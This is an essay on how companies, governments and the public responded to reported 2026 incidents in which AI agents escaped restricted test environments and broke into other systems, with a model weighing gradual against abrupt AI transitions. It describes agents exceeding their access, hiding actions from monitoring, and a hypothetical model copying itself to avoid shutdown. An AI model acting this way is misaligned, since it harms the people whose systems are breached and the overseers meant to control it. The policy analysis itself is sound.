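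OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it paused training of all its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, repaired the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

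The break-ins caused these pauses, and the pauses addressed control of AI more directly than any payment to displaced workers could. But they were short, and the companies decided for themselves when to end them. The September escape shows that the repairs made after July were not enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that neither group had verified this.

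OpenAI also put off a product launch, at least for a time. In late September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The model had not reliably kept to what its users authorised. OpenAI might have made the same decision without the July attack, but the attack had given it good reason to take that fault seriously.

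OpenAI had gone ahead with the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which began reaching customers on 3 September, six weeks after the company admitted responsibility for the attack. On 1 September, OpenAI had named Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level of its scale for hacking ability, and it limited full access to that ability to a small group of testers. This restriction is hard to attribute to the break-ins. OpenAI says it tightened its safeguards in response to the incident and, separately, to what Astra could do, and its system of risk levels predates both.

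On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Employees of AI companies signed a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Neither the commitments nor the letter obliges a company to slow down, but evaluators inside a company may more easily notice messages like those of late May.

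Amodei had wanted stronger oversight before anyone knew about the break-ins. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the *Lord of the Rings* tree creature who takes a full day to say hello. Anthropic was already calling for binding audits of the most advanced models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The change in September was that a rival's chief executive agreed to the same scrutiny.

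### What governments did

The first bill came two days after OpenAI's admission. On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. It would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do it. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

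The bill might not have applied to the attack that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents that happen outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill was still in committee in late November.

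President Trump preferred voluntary measures. In June he had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a one-page accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the four layers of checks the companies accepted: controls on models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee. The controls are supposed to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, which is close to what had happened in July.

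Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that nobody can enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord could still have some indirect legal force. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can come to shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. A victim of a later break-in might then argue in court that a company without an outside auditor had been careless.

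On 3 December, the companies agreed to the accord's first deadlines. They were to have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of the month, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Trump had also created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. In October, the force told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

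Inquiries could put more pressure on the companies. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened one into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating several AI companies and could compel them to hand over documents. Baker Botts links the FTC's investigation to the break-ins, but Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) that the investigation had begun before OpenAI's admission. The FTC's chairman has warned that companies might use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

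Congress had several older proposals to choose from. As of mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of the most important proposals, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a June draft. In November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to expand incident reporting and let states keep their own stronger laws.

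By early December, Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI before it, none of which had passed. Each would create a new regulator with the power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks a draft called the SAFE AI Act as the strongest. That bill, which has a Republican sponsor, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people.

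State governments had acted before the break-ins. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large AI developers to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its final text dates from spring 2026, judging by the title of *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026). The break-ins didn't lead to either law, though they may make officials enforce both more firmly.

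The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on AI. Official talks had already resumed in May after a gap of about two years, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. The break-ins made such a channel useful, because if American agents accidentally broke into sensitive Chinese systems, Washington would need a way to convince Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. One investor quoted in The Straits Times asked whether the two sides would define an "incident", and who would answer on each side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought a treaty limiting AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

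| Step | Under way before the July attack? | Whom it bound by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | No | Nobody |
| Promise to admit outside evaluators | Partly; Anthropic had called for audits in June | Nobody |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced two days after OpenAI's admission | Nobody; still in committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, as a June draft | Nobody; not passed |
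| White House accord | Partly; a voluntary testing scheme dated from June | Nobody, except perhaps indirectly in court |
| FTC investigation | Yes, by Axios's account | Companies the FTC orders to give evidence |
| US–China dialogue | Yes, talks resumed in May | No company |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Large AI developers, from January 2027 |

The two listed measures that could bind a company both began before the attack. The clearest effects of the break-ins were the pauses and a bill that may not have covered the break-ins themselves.

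### The other alarm

Besides the attack on a company by AI agents, people were worried that autumn that AI would soon do most of the work of improving AI. OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern", and Anthropic said eleven days later that its Claude models were leading 26% of its AI research. Amodei's September essay described self-improvement as starting to happen across the industry.

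These worries call for different remedies. Better isolation, monitoring and incident reports help contain an agent that might break into other companies' systems. They do much less about AI research that moves too fast for people to follow. That problem needs limits on the pace of progress or on how much of the work AI may do alone. The security repairs, the Kill Switch Act and the accord's rules against hacking address the break-ins, while Amodei's proposal to coordinate the industry's pace mostly addresses the worry about AI research.

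The newest bills address both the break-ins and the speed of AI development. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule fits the break-ins, but the act would also let the government limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of research. Trahan's revised bill would require companies to disclose and audit their use of AI to build new AI. The two worries can't be separated completely, because OpenAI itself concluded from the events of July that it should slow its progress when safeguards fall behind.

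Some of the response therefore came from measurements and forecasts and didn't need a harmful event. Events other than the break-ins also contributed. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Congress felt more urgency in December after hearings about a scandal at Nvidia and the risk that its chips had reached China.

### What the public thought

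In a September survey by the AP-NORC Center, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, according to *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize human control of AI, and as many wanted it to prioritize protecting workers. About two-thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. He had resisted slowing development because he feared that China would gain an advantage.

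In an October poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 33% that it would cause human extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). The public was most worried about the danger most similar to the recent break-ins, and far fewer people extended that worry to human extinction.

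Each of these figures was measured only once, after the break-ins, so they can't show how much opinion changed. People feared hackers long before 2026, and worry about losing jobs to AI had been growing for at least a year. The break-ins may have strengthened existing worries more than they created new ones. Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to *Will AI harm humans*, a September poll by CBS News.

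AI also mattered in November's midterm elections, which gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Most voters in the AP Voter Poll put the economy or democracy first, but a voter can do that and still take AI seriously. NBC also asked about AI and data centres together, and many people oppose data centres whatever they think about escaped agents.

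### Shocks without a jump in capability

The break-ins surprised the public, but AI had not suddenly become more capable. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to *GPT-6 Astra* (Epoch AI, September 2026). That is about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's estimated trend of about 14 since September 2024. OpenAI describes the model mainly responsible for the July attack as similar in scale to another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol.

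An overall score can hide faster progress in one ability, and the abilities that matter here are hacking and working together. Still, how companies used their models explains much of what happened. They loosened safeguards, configured some tests badly, and let agents keep working on problems that some of the agents could not solve. Steady progress had made the models capable enough for these mistakes to lead to break-ins.

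A society can therefore experience shocks without a jump in AI capability or the loss of a tenth of its jobs in a year. This weakens the case for an abrupt transition, because a more gradual one may also produce alarming events. But steady progress can still be fast, so the matter isn't settled. If AI had improved a fifth as fast, companies might have found these weaknesses quietly, or the agents might have failed so clumsily at first that people learned to dismiss them.

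### Whether a worse attack would have done more

On one reading, these months show that severe hardship is not needed to provoke a protective response. An attack that killed nobody prompted two leading companies to interrupt training within weeks. Members of both parties wrote bills about control of AI, and the largest companies accepted outside auditors, at least on paper. Hubinger and Shah had expected warnings to influence mainly AI companies and researchers, which is roughly what happened. The companies also had their own reasons to act, since they had broken into other people's systems and might face lawsuits.

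The opposite reading is that few measures became binding because the harm was so modest. Training resumed, Astra went on sale, and AP found in December that the companies were still developing more advanced models. Trump could call warnings about AI a "hoax", which would have been much harder after a thousand deaths. A larger attack might also have persuaded Congress to finish one of its bills before the end of the year.

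The first reading explains the companies' behaviour better. The second may be right about Congress, but it assumes that more suffering would have produced a protective response. More deaths would not have closed the gap in the Kill Switch Act, and they might have strengthened Trump's fear of falling behind China or the demand for more powerful AI to defend against attacks. Four and a half months is also a short time in which to judge Congress. If it moved at the pace of its response to the *Exxon Valdez* spill, it would finish an AI law in December 2027.

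Democrats would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, and their majorities are too small for that. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law when the new Congress meets in January 2027, Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, in July 2028, though the government could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (September 2026).

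## Whether the protection is worth the hardship

A law like the SAFE AI Act would help only if people still controlled AI when its measures took effect. The two remaining premises are that the response to a shock would come before the point of no return (premise 5) and that the protection would be worth the hardship (premise 6). Nobody can measure either in advance, but simple arithmetic shows which guesses matter most.

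Suppose a response takes two years, from the first alarm to the first inspection, and the point of no return is equally likely to come at any moment in the five years after the shock. The response then has a 60% chance of coming in time. If that period is three years instead of five, the chance falls to 33%, and if it is twenty years, the chance rises to 90%.

Unemployment could look the same whether weak or strong AI had caused the layoffs, so a government might not know how long it had.

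Acting in stages would improve the odds. An order that stopped the most dangerous training within two months would have a 94% chance of coming in time, even if the point of no return were certain to come within three years. But the order would have to stay in force until permanent rules replaced it, and OpenAI's September pause lasted only 11 days.

### A simple model

One formula can hold the main considerations:

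expected loss = H + q × L × (1 − n × r × t)

H is the hardship of the transition, q is the chance of a catastrophe without an adequate response, and L is the harm that catastrophe would do. The chance that people notice the danger is n, the chance that they then take the right action is r, and the chance that the action comes in time is t. The chance of a successful response is n × r × t.

The numbers below are only illustrations. L is 1,000, so one unit of loss is a thousandth of the cost of a catastrophe.

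| Transition | n | r | t | Chance of a successful response | q | Expected loss before hardship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.108 | 0.2 | 178.4 |
| Abrupt, little time to act | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.108 | 0.2 | 178.4 |
| Abrupt, more time to act | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.216 | 0.2 | 156.8 |
| Abrupt, more time but more danger | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.216 | 0.228 | 178.8 |

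When an abrupt transition leaves little time, people are three times as likely to notice the danger as in a gradual one, but a third as likely to act in time. These effects cancel out, and the gradual transition is better because it causes less hardship.

With more time to act, an abrupt transition saves 21.6 units, so it is worthwhile if the extra hardship is less than that. But the saving disappears if the abruptness also raises the chance of catastrophe from 20% to about 22.8%. Cunningham and colleagues gave a reason to expect some increase, since people would have less time to put safeguards in place.

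The economists Steven Davis and Till von Wachter studied American men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs. Those laid off when unemployment was below 6% went on to lose earnings worth about 1.4 years of their former pay. For those laid off when it was above 8%, the loss was about 2.8 years' pay. Unemployment would pass 8% in the country that loses 16 million jobs in one year, but probably not reach 6% in the country that loses them over fifteen. By these figures, the extra hardship in the first country would be about 1.4 years' pay for each of the 16 million people, which equals about seven weeks' pay for each of its 160 million workers.

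In the favourable case, abruptness lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 2.2 percentage points. That reduction would justify losing seven weeks of everyone's pay if the catastrophe cost more than about six and a half years of pay, and permanent loss of control could easily cost more. Lost pay leaves out illness and broken families, but even if we doubled the figure to account for them, the hardship would be small beside a catastrophe on that scale.

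Premise 6 therefore depends less on how bad unemployment is than on whether abruptness makes catastrophe less likely. If a catastrophe cost the equivalent of twenty years of everyone's pay, lowering its chance by 0.7 percentage points would justify the extra hardship. Nobody can estimate the chance that precisely. If abruptness instead raised the chance by the same amount, people would suffer the hardship and also face a higher risk of catastrophe.

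### What the model leaves out

The table uses the same r for both kinds of transition, although frightened politicians may choose worse policies. If panic halved r to 0.2 in the abrupt transition with more time, the chance of a successful response would fall back to 0.108.

A wrong response can also be worse than none, as the arms race after Sputnik showed. In the abrupt transition, there is a 54% chance that people notice the danger but don't take the right action, compared with 18% in the gradual one. Suppose a quarter of these mistaken responses double the chance of catastrophe, perhaps by speeding up a race with China. The saving from the abrupt transition then falls from 21.6 units to 3.6, and it falls to zero if the share is 30%.

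The model also gives each country only one chance to respond. If fifteen years of gradual change brought three independent chances, each with a 10.8% probability of success, the probability of at least one success would be 29%, higher than in the most favourable abrupt case. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because whatever blocked the first response might block the next.

### An early shock followed by slow progress

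The best path might combine a small early shock with slow progress afterwards. Suppose the shock gave people a 70% chance of noticing the danger, while slow progress kept the chance of acting in time at 90%. With r still at 0.4, the chance of a successful response would be about 25%. The expected loss before counting hardship would be 149.6 units, lower than in any row of the table.

The calculation has a problem because it assumes slow AI progress. If progress slows because the shock persuaded governments to act, the protective response has already succeeded, so the calculation is circular. If progress slows for some other reason, such as a chip shortage, the path depends on luck.

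A small shock may also attract less notice than the calculation assumes. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were about as close to an early, limited shock as anyone could hope for, but they had led to no new binding limit by December. A very early shock also gives people years to get used to what happened before the greater danger arrives.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for decades, instead suggests moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing briefly before using it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

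He considers only the interests of people alive today. They have on average about 40 years left, and he supposes that superintelligence could raise this to about 1,400 by curing disease and ageing. If the only choices were to launch it now or never, launching it would increase their life expectancy unless the chance of it killing everyone was above 97%.

Waiting makes sense if safety research reduces the danger quickly enough to make up for the people who die in the meantime. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year. Bostrom's simplest formula then gives a best delay of about 3.2 years, when the risk would be just under 10%. If the risk started at 5%, or started at 20% but fell by only 1% a year, the best delay would be zero.

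Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the real system to study. They might make very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about another year. A pause at that stage would therefore improve safety more than an equally long pause now.

Bostrom's argument doesn't support an early shock followed by slow progress. He wants the pause because researchers could learn from the finished system, and that reason would hold even if the public noticed nothing. His path might also remove the warning. If a company kept its AGI confined during the pause, the system would take hardly any jobs, and mass layoffs would begin only after the company had decided to release it.

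Bostrom is also wary of the public anger that people hoping for a shock want to provoke. He thinks a moratorium is more likely to become permanent if it comes from a mass movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. Some campaigners would welcome a permanent ban, but for Bostrom it would mean losing the cures that superintelligence could bring. By his figures, about 170,000 people die every day. That is a reason to hurry if superintelligence would save many of them, but it has no bearing on whether a shock would make people safer.

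In a preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stresses that a full judgement must consider other factors, including the risk to humanity's long-term survival. Extinction would count as far worse if the assessment included all the people who might live in future, and this could justify a much longer wait. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

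### Who bears the hardship

The model adds everyone's losses together, so it can't show whether they are distributed fairly. Everyone might benefit from protection against a catastrophe, including the owners of AI companies, but displaced workers would bear most of the hardship. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) cites evidence that workers displaced from middle-skilled jobs still earn less a decade later than they did before.

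Many workers displaced by AI would get little help. Common Dreams' *AI Is Changing Work—Our Unemployment Insurance System Must Change With It* reports that only about one in four unemployed Americans receives unemployment benefits, and fewer than 13% in some states. It adds that many of the workers most exposed to AI are women in clerical jobs, especially Black women.

Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early superintelligence and less to lose if it goes wrong. An 80-year-old with cancer and a 23-year-old looking for a first office job could therefore reasonably want the transition to happen at different speeds.

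Displaced workers wouldn't have agreed to bear this hardship. Democracies sometimes impose hardship on a few people to protect everyone, as with conscription or quarantine, but a legislature can debate those measures, compensate the people affected and end them when the emergency is over. A shock from AI would come without a vote, and nobody could promise displaced workers that their losses would lead to better control of AI.

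Compensation would make a shock fairer and might not weaken the warning as much as people fear. The Covid payments reduced poverty, but people still knew that millions had lost their jobs. If people notice the layoffs themselves, relief lowers H without lowering n very much, and campaigners who want a strong response would have no good reason to oppose unemployment benefits.

Relief might still reduce the pressure for deeper reform. Hall observes in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* that Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal while strikes and popular movements threatened something more radical. But that pressure came from people organising for their own benefit, not from outsiders who had decided those people should suffer.

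### Hoping for a shock, allowing one and causing one

Many philosophers distinguish harm that someone intends as a means from harm that they only foresee. The doctrine of double effect holds that intended harm is harder to justify than an equal amount of foreseen harm. A company that sells an AI accountant may expect accountants to lose their jobs, but its plan would work just as well if they all found better jobs. If someone causes layoffs to frighten the public, the harm is intended as a means, because the plan depends on the layoffs hurting people.

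A person who judges actions only by their results might reply that a deliberate shock would be justified if it reduced the chance of catastrophe enough. Showing that it would requires precise estimates, which nobody has. The layoffs would be certain, but the estimated benefit would depend on guesses about q, n, r and t, made by someone who already wanted to act.

Allowing harm can be almost as bad as causing it if the person had a duty to prevent it. Suppose a safety tester finds that a model can escape its restrictions and says nothing, hoping that a public escape will persuade people to act. The tester didn't build the model, but preventing escapes was the tester's job. A senator who blocks relief for laid-off workers so that voters will feel the crisis is in a similar position, unlike a campaigner who has no power to stop the layoffs.

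Hoping for a disaster that would prompt protection harms nobody directly, but someone who is counting on one may put less effort into preventing it. One test is whether they would be just as pleased to get the protection without the disaster. If so, they can prepare to push for protection if a disaster happens while still trying to prevent one.

Causing a shock could also discredit everyone who had warned about AI. In May 1886, while American workers were striking for an eight-hour day, somebody threw a bomb at police during a rally near Chicago's Haymarket Square. Nobody proved who threw it, but a court convicted eight anarchists, and employers and newspapers used the bombing against the whole labour movement. Membership of the Knights of Labor, the largest workers' organisation, fell from about 700,000 that year to about 100,000 in 1890, although failed strikes and internal quarrels also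 contributed.

In the model's abrupt transition with more time to act, the chance of a successful response is 21.6%. If somebody caused the shock on purpose, and exposure would prevent a successful response, a 50% chance of exposure would cut this to 10.8%, the same as in the gradual transition. Even this comparison favors the deliberate shock, because it leaves out damage that could last into later debates about AI.

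Warnings can lose credibility even when nobody does anything wrong. Bostrom warns that if people call for a pause, are ignored, and no catastrophe follows, the public may stop believing them. Hall recalls that educated people in the 1960s were wrongly certain that a "population bomb" would become the defining issue of their time. Bostrom also fears that some campaigners will become violent, making careful laws harder to pass.

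### Measuring slow losses

A gradual transition could match the best abrupt case in the table, without the extra hardship, if its chance of being noticed rose from 0.3 to 0.6. That would double the chance of a successful response to 21.6%.

Better measurement is the obvious way to do this. Hall thinks neither companies nor the government can yet measure precisely how many jobs AI has removed. In late 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would make large companies and federal agencies report quarterly on how AI had changed their workforces. The reports would cover layoffs, hiring, retraining and positions left empty because of automation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill calls for agencies to report AI-related job cuts*.

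Empty positions matter most in a gradual transition, where much of the job loss happens without dismissals. A national count of these positions could make that loss visible.

But the count's accuracy would depend on the companies' answers. Fox News' *AI could drive US unemployment to 20%, senators warn* notes that each company would decide which changes counted as AI-related, and that small businesses might not have to report. Companies might overstate AI job losses to impress investors, or understate them if the figures could lead to a tax. The government would need a common definition of an AI-related change and the power to check answers against payroll records.

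Congress has shown little urgency about collecting the figures. The bill had bipartisan support but had stalled by late October, according to World Journal's *擔心AI讓大批勞工丟工作 民主黨參議員提案擴大失業保險*, which relays reporting by *The New York Times*. Even good figures might change little unless people saw them in a form that made the trend clear, as in the frozen-lake experiment.

### Laws that activate themselves

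Hall also proposes commitments that take effect only if unemployment reaches a certain level. AI companies could promise now to share their profits and compensate displaced workers in that case. Companies that don't expect mass unemployment would risk little by agreeing, and workers wouldn't have to wait for Congress to react.

Several similar proposals appeared in 2026. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* suggests cash, training and wage insurance that expand when disruption from AI passes defined thresholds. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* reports that Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill in October that would extend unemployment benefits from 26 weeks to 52 if the unemployment rate reached 8.5%.

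Wyden's threshold would work much better in an abrupt transition than in a gradual one. If unemployment started at 4%, the one-year country would reach 8.5% in its sixth month. The fifteen-year country would peak at about 4.7%, so the extra benefits would never begin. A threshold of 5 million total jobs lost to AI would take effect in the fourth month in the one-year country and in the fifth year in the fifteen-year country. But nobody yet collects the figures on AI and jobs needed to calculate that total.

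A House bill, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, would tax AI companies immediately and raise the rate if unemployment rose. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, explains that companies would pay according to their AI revenue or the value of the tokens (small pieces of text that AI systems process) they sold, whichever was higher. The money would create jobs in areas such as building and childcare. Congressional records show that the bill went to two committees.

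Some economists object that taxing profits would be more efficient, because companies could first use AI as productively as possible. In an interview that TaxProf Blog excerpts, a defender of the bill replies that a tax on AI itself would grow along with the problem.

Jonathan Choi and Paul Connell, two law professors, would tie the tax to wages instead. According to TaxProf Blog's *Choi & Connell* (2026), they argue that any fixed policy will do serious harm if it wrongly assumes either that AI replaces workers or that it makes them more productive. Their rule would tax AI when real wages fell and subsidise it when they rose, with an independent body setting the rate. Wages might also give an earlier signal than unemployment, as they do in the model by Imas and colleagues.

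Economic triggers, however, are a poor guide to the danger of losing control of AI. If AI raised wages while becoming harder to control, Choi and Connell's rule would subsidise it. A separate trigger would have to be based on what AI systems can do. Some companies already have "if-then commitments" to take specific safety measures if a test shows a dangerous ability. OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra followed this pattern and didn't depend on anyone being hurt.

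These commitments fail if people can't agree that a system has crossed a threshold. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out that companies set different thresholds, that outsiders have no reliable way to check them, and that competition encourages companies to carry on. They want governments to verify and enforce the commitments.

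Politicians can also switch off an automatic rule. A 1997 American law cut Medicare payments to doctors whenever spending grew too quickly. Congress let one cut take effect in 2002, repeatedly overrode later ones, and abolished the rule in 2015. Workers would defend a trigger that paid them benefits, but a trigger that stopped AI training would have powerful opponents and few defenders.

### Policies drafted before a crisis

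Drafting good policies in advance would raise r, the chance that notice leads to the right action. If r doubled from 0.4 to 0.8, the chance of a successful response in the gradual transition would again reach 21.6%. The same drafts would help even more after a shock, because more people would be demanding action. In the abrupt transition with more time, the chance would reach 43.2%. Good preparation therefore makes a shock less harmful and more useful, but that doesn't by itself make a shock desirable.

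Hall thinks the United States has done surprisingly well by waiting for crises before acting. He still recommends preparing for an AI crisis, because a frightened Congress will choose from whatever ideas are available. It did this with the drug bill after thalidomide. The ideas available now include bans on data centres and on AI in whole industries. He thinks economists and political scientists may have only a couple of years to develop better ones.

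*Embodied AI* (2025), which concerns robots and other machines controlled by AI, raises the question of what proof a worker would need to show that AI had taken their job. Requiring strong proof would leave most people affected by gradual job losses with nothing, while requiring none would turn the programme into ordinary unemployment insurance, which might be simpler.

Governments need more than a draft law to respond to a loss of control over AI. Mengesha and colleagues list many possible crises and work out what a government would have to be able to do in each. In one, an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers. A government would need to know who would detect this, which agency would take charge, and what legal power it had to make a computing company shut the model down.

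Preparing for a range of crises is safer than preparing for only one. Britain ranked pandemic influenza as its top risk from 2008 to 2020, but its plans didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid-19. Mengesha and colleagues add that Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging dangers more than two years away, which could exclude much of the danger from advanced AI.

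In a small trial, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of the 65 government abilities on their list. They rated 12 of the 13 indispensable in one loss-of-control scenario. If a government had a 90% chance of having each of the 12 ready, and these chances were independent, it would have only a 28% chance of having them all ready. Existing institutions seemed better prepared for biological and cyber attacks than for loss of control. The researchers made the ratings themselves and warn against treating the results as firm.

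A government can start building such abilities without suffering an AI disaster. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for China to set up systems for early warning and emergency response to AI risks, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). China can build on a general emergency law that covers everything from prevention to recovery. It is unclear whether those systems would work against an AI that was hiding from its operators.

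*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests a way to practise. AI companies would use an established engineering method to work out how their safeguards might fail, then share the results with governments for use in exercises. Companies would have to reveal embarrassing weaknesses, so governments would probably need to promise confidentiality or require disclosure by law.

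### Demonstrations and ambiguous warnings

A public demonstration could warn people convincingly without harming anyone. In 2007 researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands to its electrical controls. Television viewers saw the machine shake and pour out smoke, which made an abstract danger to the power grid easy to understand. The industry was slower to respond, and in 2010 the body responsible for the grid's reliability issued another alert asking companies to fix the weakness.

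*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks, but does not answer, how researchers could set up controlled scenarios that serve as convincing warning shots. Showing that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown might persuade some of the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study, unless they dismissed the test as contrived.

Letting sceptics help design the test would make it harder to dismiss. They could say in advance what result would change their minds, and independent observers could check that nobody had coached the AI. The organisers would also have to publish failures, because a demonstration would start to look like a staged shock if they showed the public only the frightening results.

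Real incidents will usually be less clear than a good demonstration. An AI agent might send data to an unknown computer because it was trying to escape, because it misunderstood an instruction, or because a person had broken into the system. Investigators might need months to find out which, and by then the company could have deleted the records.

Governments could decide in advance how to respond to an incident whose cause is still uncertain. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes requiring companies to report incidents within 24 hours of discovering them, including any event that weakens a company's case that its system is safe. Under this rule, OpenAI would probably have had to report the messages its agents exchanged in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But the rule would work only if company staff recognised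 what they had found and the agency receiving the report had people who could understand it.

The early steps should cause little disruption, because most ambiguous warnings may be harmless. If each of ten warnings had a 10% chance of being serious, there would be a 35% chance that all ten were false alarms. After ten unnecessary shutdowns, few people would support an eleventh. Bostrom warns that a pause that comes too early could make people less willing to pause later. Keeping the records and calling in outside investigators would disrupt little each time, and a government could reserve a halt to training for cases where the investigators couldn't rule out an escape.
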